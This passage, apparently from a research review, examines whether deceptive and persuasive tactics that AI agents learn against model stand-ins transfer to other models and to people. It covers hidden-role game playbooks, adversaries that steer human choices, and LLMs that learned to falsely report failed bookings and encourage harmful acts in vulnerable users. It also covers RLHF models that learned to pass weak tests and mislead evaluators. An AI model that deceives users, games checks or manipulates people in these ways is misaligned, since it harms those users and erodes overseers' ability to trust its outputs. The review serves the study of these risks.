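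| Text given to one side | Deceiving side | Honest side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playbook from the same game | +76 | +26 | +51 |
| Playbook from all three games | +47 | −97 | −25 |
| Playbook from the other two games | +39 | −64 | −13 |
| General advice, written without seeing any game | +7 | −41 | −17 |

Only the playbook from the same game clearly helped overall, mostly in Werewolf, where it raised the werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67%. The general advice raised it only to 43%, so the playbook did more than prompt the model to think about strategy. The playbook barely changed the results in Spyfall and Resistance.

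The results for the deceiving side are more favorable to Ying and colleagues' claim than the averages are. A playbook from the other two games produced about half the gain of one from the same game, but its 95% interval runs from −35 to +109, so the true effect could be zero. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the corresponding changes were +27 for the other games' playbook and −10 for the same game's, neither clearly different from zero.

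The target stayed the same in all these games, since the opponents were copies of the player without the added text. He et al. note that the gains may not hold against other opponents. An earlier draft, *Social Gym and SPARTAN*, did change the opponents. In that experiment, GPT-5 wrote a playbook from three other hidden-role games, and several models used it when playing the Spies in Resistance. The table shows their win rates without and with the playbook.

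| Model playing the Spies | Against itself | Against GPT-5 | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% → 63% | (same) | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% → 47% | 13% → 10% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% → 53% | 10% → 23% | 30% → 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% → 30% | 47% → 47% | 93% → 100% |

The same playbook helped Qwen against GPT-5 and hurt it against GPT-4o. The draft offers two explanations. The playbook may exploit habits particular to GPT-5, or it may work against strong opponents in general and backfire against weaker ones. The difference could also be due to chance, since each win rate comes from only 30 games and the 26-point gap between Qwen's two results is about 1.8 standard errors. The playbook also didn't improve GPT-5's results as the Spies against itself, so there was no original advantage to test for transfer.

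Another experiment in the draft gave six other models a playbook written by GPT-5-mini, and three of them won 13 to 24 percentage points more often as the Spies. This shows that a model can sometimes use tactics another model wrote down. But the opponent was always GPT-5-mini, so the experiment didn't test the tactics on a different target.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet shown the same bids, taken from an agent before and after revision, to different listeners. Such a test would use Ying and colleagues' existing bidders, with their instructions frozen. The listeners would be GPT-4o, models from several other developers, and people who hire for this kind of work, who would earn more if the bidder they chose could do the job. None of the listeners would see the true figures.

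Suppose GPT-4o chose the original bidder 12% of the time and the revised one 56%, while people chose them 20% and 42% of the time. The revision would have gained 44 percentage points with GPT-4o and 22 with people, so 50% of the gain would carry over to people. Both versions would have to bid in the same format, and the experimenter should swap the order of the two bidders. In five of Ying and colleagues' seven multi-turn pairings where deception was allowed, the second bidder won at least 80% of contests. That may reflect which models bid second, or GPT-4o may favour whichever bidder speaks last.

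A high share would show that the bids persuade people, but not that the lies are the reason. Before the listeners choose, the experimenter could ask them how likely the bidder is to meet the deadline and the budget. Some listeners would read a version with only the false claims corrected. If the revised bid kept its advantage after the corrections, the agent had mainly learned to write better proposals. If the advantage disappeared and the listeners who read the lies had believed them, it had learned to deceive. The revised lies might also work on other models but not on people, as the ring attack did in Go.

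Real clients have a defence that identical text leaves out, because they can ask the junior developer for a reference or a week-by-week plan. A bidder whose tactics suit a client that only reads may have no good answer.

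## Training on stand-ins for people: choice experiments, user feedback and persuasion

Unlike self-play, training against a stand-in for a person sets the agent against a program that imitates a person's choices, feedback or opinions and usually stays fixed while the agent learns. The agent can therefore pick up tricks that a learning opponent would have learned to resist, as did the adversary that beat KataGo at Go. But a stand-in built from human data may share human habits, and a trick that exploits one of those habits should work on people too.

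### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, worked in three steps. They took records of people doing a simple task and fitted a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. They froze that network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. Then they tested the adversary on new people, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They did this for three tasks:

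| Task | People the network learned from | New people tested | Result with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the square the adversary favoured |
| Reacting to symbols | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |

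In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever the chosen square paid out. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, with the goal of steering people towards one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 payments to each square, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target.

In simulations, the adversary placed payments on the favoured square when the simulated player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the favoured one. The adversary then placed a payment on the square they had just left.

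All the feedback was true, but people saw only the rewards from the square they chose. This works like selective disclosure, because it gives people reason to think the favoured square is more rewarding when both give rewards equally often. Nobody asked them what they believed, so the evidence for a false belief is indirect.

The adversary drew 76.4% of choices to the favoured square when it played the network and 70% when it played people. If an untrained adversary would draw 50%, then (70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50), or 76%, of the gain from training carried over to people. The 50% is assumed from the equal payments, since no untrained adversary played the same people.

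In the second task, people saw 350 symbols and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary chose the order without seeing anyone's responses. It put more of the rare symbols near the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. This exploits lapses of attention, involves no deception and doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

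The trust game is closer to ordinary deception. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could hand any part of it to the adversary. That amount tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. People in the training data usually handed over more after a generous repayment. The adversary began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Like the pool shark's deliberate misses, the early repayments were a false signal of how it would behave later.

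### When a trick that fools the model also fools people

An adversary that trains only against a network can exploit habits that the network copied from people, such as investing more after a generous repayment, but it can also exploit errors in the network's imitation of them. The network learned from people whom nobody was trying to manipulate. An adversary may therefore push it into situations that no one in the data had faced, where its predictions are little more than guesses, and a trick that relies on a bad guess will fail on people.

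Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks, with at most ten memory units, partly to limit such errors. In the two-squares task and the trust game, the adversaries still did somewhat worse against people than against the networks. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data.

In the two-squares task, they also trained an adversary to exploit Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. It drew 73.8% of choices from a network that imitated Q-learning but only 58.1% from the network that imitated people. The adversary for people drew only 55.2% of choices from the network that imitated Q-learning. Relative to the 50% baseline, the adversary for Q-learning kept about 34% of its gain when it faced the other network, and the adversary for people kept about 20%.

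The same adversary kept 76% of its gain when it moved from a model of people to real people, but 20% when it moved to a model of another kind of learner. Q-learning also forms expectations from evidence, so doing that wasn't enough to make a target vulnerable. The target also had to respond to rewards in a particular way. The swaps between learners involved only simulated players, so nobody has measured how the adversary trained against Q-learning would do against people.

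Researchers can also find such a habit without training anything. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether psychological principles or quantitative models would steer choices better, using the task that Dezfouli and colleagues later adopted. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the most successful entry, which they designed by hand around the idea that people like regularity. The favoured square gave rewards in a regular pattern, with gradually longer gaps, as long as a person kept choosing it. When the person tried the other square, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only after they committed to the favoured square again.

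This schedule drew 69.8% of choices from 262 people, nearly the same share as the trained adversary. The two studies tested different people at different times, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that an accurate idea about people can work as well as training against a model of them.

Experiments with images give a weaker example of habits that people and neural networks share. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that small changes designed to make networks misclassify pictures also influenced people who saw the pictures only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* confirms that people and networks share some sensitivities, but finds that such changes affect networks far more. Their effect on people therefore falls between that of the trick in the trust game, which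 worked well, and that of the ring attack in Go, which people can easily resist.

### Simulated users

Developers have reason to train language models directly on users' feedback, such as a thumbs-up after a helpful answer, because the feedback is free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on its best- and worst-rated conversations with simulated users. In three of their four settings, a copy of the model from before this training supplied the users' ratings. This resembles self-play in that the model learned from a copy of itself, but the copy had a different role and never learned to resist manipulation.

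In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a poor rating when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, a user is considering something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks. These are clear cases of false signalling and selective disclosure.

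In a third setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. At first, all of them gave good ratings if it encouraged them. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, so they divided the users into a gullible minority who rewarded encouragement and a majority who rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with a description of the user that hinted at which group they belonged to.

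Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose gullible users approve only of encouragement and the others approve only of caution. A model that is cautious with everyone earns approval from 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone earns it from 2%. A model that tells the two groups apart and responds to each accordingly gains the last 2% without losing approval from anyone else.

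This behaviour has elements of both explanations. Encouraging drug use is specific to one kind of user and would lose reward with the others. But to know whom to encourage, the model needs a general ability to infer character from text, which it probably gained in its original training on human writing. It then learned from reward which answer to give each kind of user. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible, so it doesn't depend on that label.

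No real users took part. Whether the result would carry over to them depends on whether vulnerable people reveal themselves through similar cues and reward the same answers. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves, so it isn't an estimate of how many people are gullible. They argue that the result matters as long as a few users give feedback of this kind.

This kind of targeting makes transfer hard to test. If a model behaves badly with 2% of users, an experimenter who tries it on 50 random people has about a 36% chance of meeting none of those users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. In the version with 2% gullible users, the model scored no differently from the original.

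Training could also change the form of the deception. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from learning to falsely claim that a booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to detect.

### People who check the answers

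*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to human supervision. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

In one task, Wen and colleagues had a model answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on the public preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

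For the other task, programming, Wen and colleagues had too little human feedback to train a reward model. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, but people in a pilot study had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. So the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests that came with the problem.

They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgments. In the table, the false positive rate is the proportion of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and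 after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human evaluators approved more outputs after training, although hardly any more of the outputs were correct. With the first training signal, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

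The programming result shows how the skill carried over. A program that handles small, simple inputs but fails on harder ones earns full reward if it passes the two easiest tests, and it also gets past a person who writes only easy tests. Some incorrect programs passed every test that evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but evaluators caught only the original model's error.

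The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on testing. As in the trust game, the stand-in reproduced a real human habit, and the model learned to exploit it. The reward's correlation with a human evaluator's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

When answering the questions, both the original model and the trained one sometimes invented quotations or statistics. The original model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. After training, they were more convincing, and the model more often picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

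Wen and colleagues tested whether any further training would make a model more fluent and its mistakes more persuasive. They trained versions on true correctness, rewarding only the right choice on the questions and only programs that passed every test. These versions became more accurate, and their false positive rates rose much less. The misleading behaviour therefore came mainly from training on an imperfect imitation of human judgment.

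It is less certain that the models were deceiving anyone in Chen and colleagues' sense, which requires the target's belief to differ from the sender's. A model may defend a wrong answer because it has misread the passage, in which case it believes the answer too. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Here the method did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal record of its mistakes, or the method may have failed to find it.

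The models were also small even for 2024, at about 7 billion parameters, and the programming results depend on only ten evaluators. A supervisor with more than ten minutes could run more tests, but many real supervisors have less time than these evaluators did and no bonus for being right.

### Persuading one model and then others

As with the votes in Avalon, a change of opinion doesn't always involve deception, so a study that measures only changes of opinion can't show how much deception took place.

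Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained small language models to persuade a fixed model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then tested them on two others. The persuader had to argue for a claim on a controversial subject. After each exchange, the target rated its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score:

S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

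If the target starts with ratings of 1 and 3 and ends with 2 and 2, S rises from 0.25 to 0.5, a shift of 25 percentage points. Training rewarded the persuader for raising S, with a larger reward for the same shift when the target already agreed with most of the claim.

Han and colleagues compared this basic training with ToMAP, their extended version. In ToMAP, the persuader first lists likely objections, and a separate program predicts from the conversation how strongly the target holds each one. They started from two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many points training added to each persuader's average shift over three sets of topics, with the share of gain retained in brackets.

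| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (training target) | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, basic training | +6.3 | +7.5 (120%) | −5.3 (−84%) |
| Qwen, ToMAP | +10.8 | +5.9 (55%) | +0.5 (5%) |
| Llama, basic training | +9.0 | +9.8 (110%) | +9.4 (105%) |
| Llama, ToMAP | +13.8 | +11.0 (80%) | +11.2 (81%) |

All four persuaders trained against the same target, but they differed greatly in how much of the gain they kept against other targets. The Llama persuaders did well against every target. Basic training made the Qwen persuader better at persuading the Llama target but worse at persuading Phi-4. A test on only one new target could therefore have supported either explanation, depending on the target. Two starting models are too few to tell why one generalised better than the other.

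Predicting the target's objections helped more against the training target than against the Llama target, possibly because the attitude predictor learned opinions peculiar to Qwen2.5-7B. Both ToMAP persuaders therefore kept a smaller share of their gain on the Llama target than the persuaders with basic training did. Even so, the Llama persuader with ToMAP had a larger absolute gain against both new targets than the one with basic training.

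These results are about opinions on disputed subjects, where agreeing isn't necessarily a mistake. They also don't show that the training would help against people. Han and colleagues report that language models and people largely agree in their judgments of persuasion, which is some reason to use a model as a stand-in. But models can be much easier to influence. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes an experiment in which language models played a game designed for people, choosing between baskets of hidden prizes. The researchers presented one option as the default, suggested it or highlighted it, and found that misleading hints swayed the models far more than they sway people. A persuader trained against a model could learn to rely on such hints and gain little from them with a person.

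### Persuading people

The best evidence on persuading people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems competed with ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

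In a follow-up study, the AI still beat the experts even though they could practise against it, review their past performance and see what it would have said at important moments. The experts matched the AI only when the researchers made it reply at human speed and with messages of human length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly.

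That explanation doesn't assume that the AI has special insight into the person or exploits a flaw peculiar to them. Many people will be more persuaded by ten reasons than by three, and a language model can produce ten in seconds. The reasons don't have to be false, though a person who receives that many claims has little time to check them. The experiments compared AI systems with human experts, so they don't show what training against AI targets would add.

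Some of the ability to influence people is present without any such training. Sabour, Liu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 233 people (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). They gave some AI agents only a simple manipulative goal, and gave others a set of established psychological strategies as well. The agents with only the goal swayed people's financial and emotional decisions about as well as the others, probably because language models have already been trained on a great deal of human argument, advice and salesmanship, so a goal alone is enough for them to use manipulative tactics.

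*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but uneven ability in a language model, Llama 3.3. People and the model rewrote personal stories to fool a program trained to tell true accounts from invented ones. They had up to ten attempts and saw the program's verdict after each. Llama had no training for the task, but it made invented stories pass as true in 90.6% of cases, compared with 52.7% for people. It made true stories pass as invented in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 52.2% for people. Llama's rewriting seems to have made stories sound more truthful, whichever result the task required. The target was a program, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have believed the stories.

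Separating this existing ability from what training adds requires testing people with the same model before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did. Evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs before reinforcement learning, and training added 18 to 24 percentage points. The starting figures overstate the original models' ability, because an evaluator who guessed between two answers would accept half of the wrong ones.
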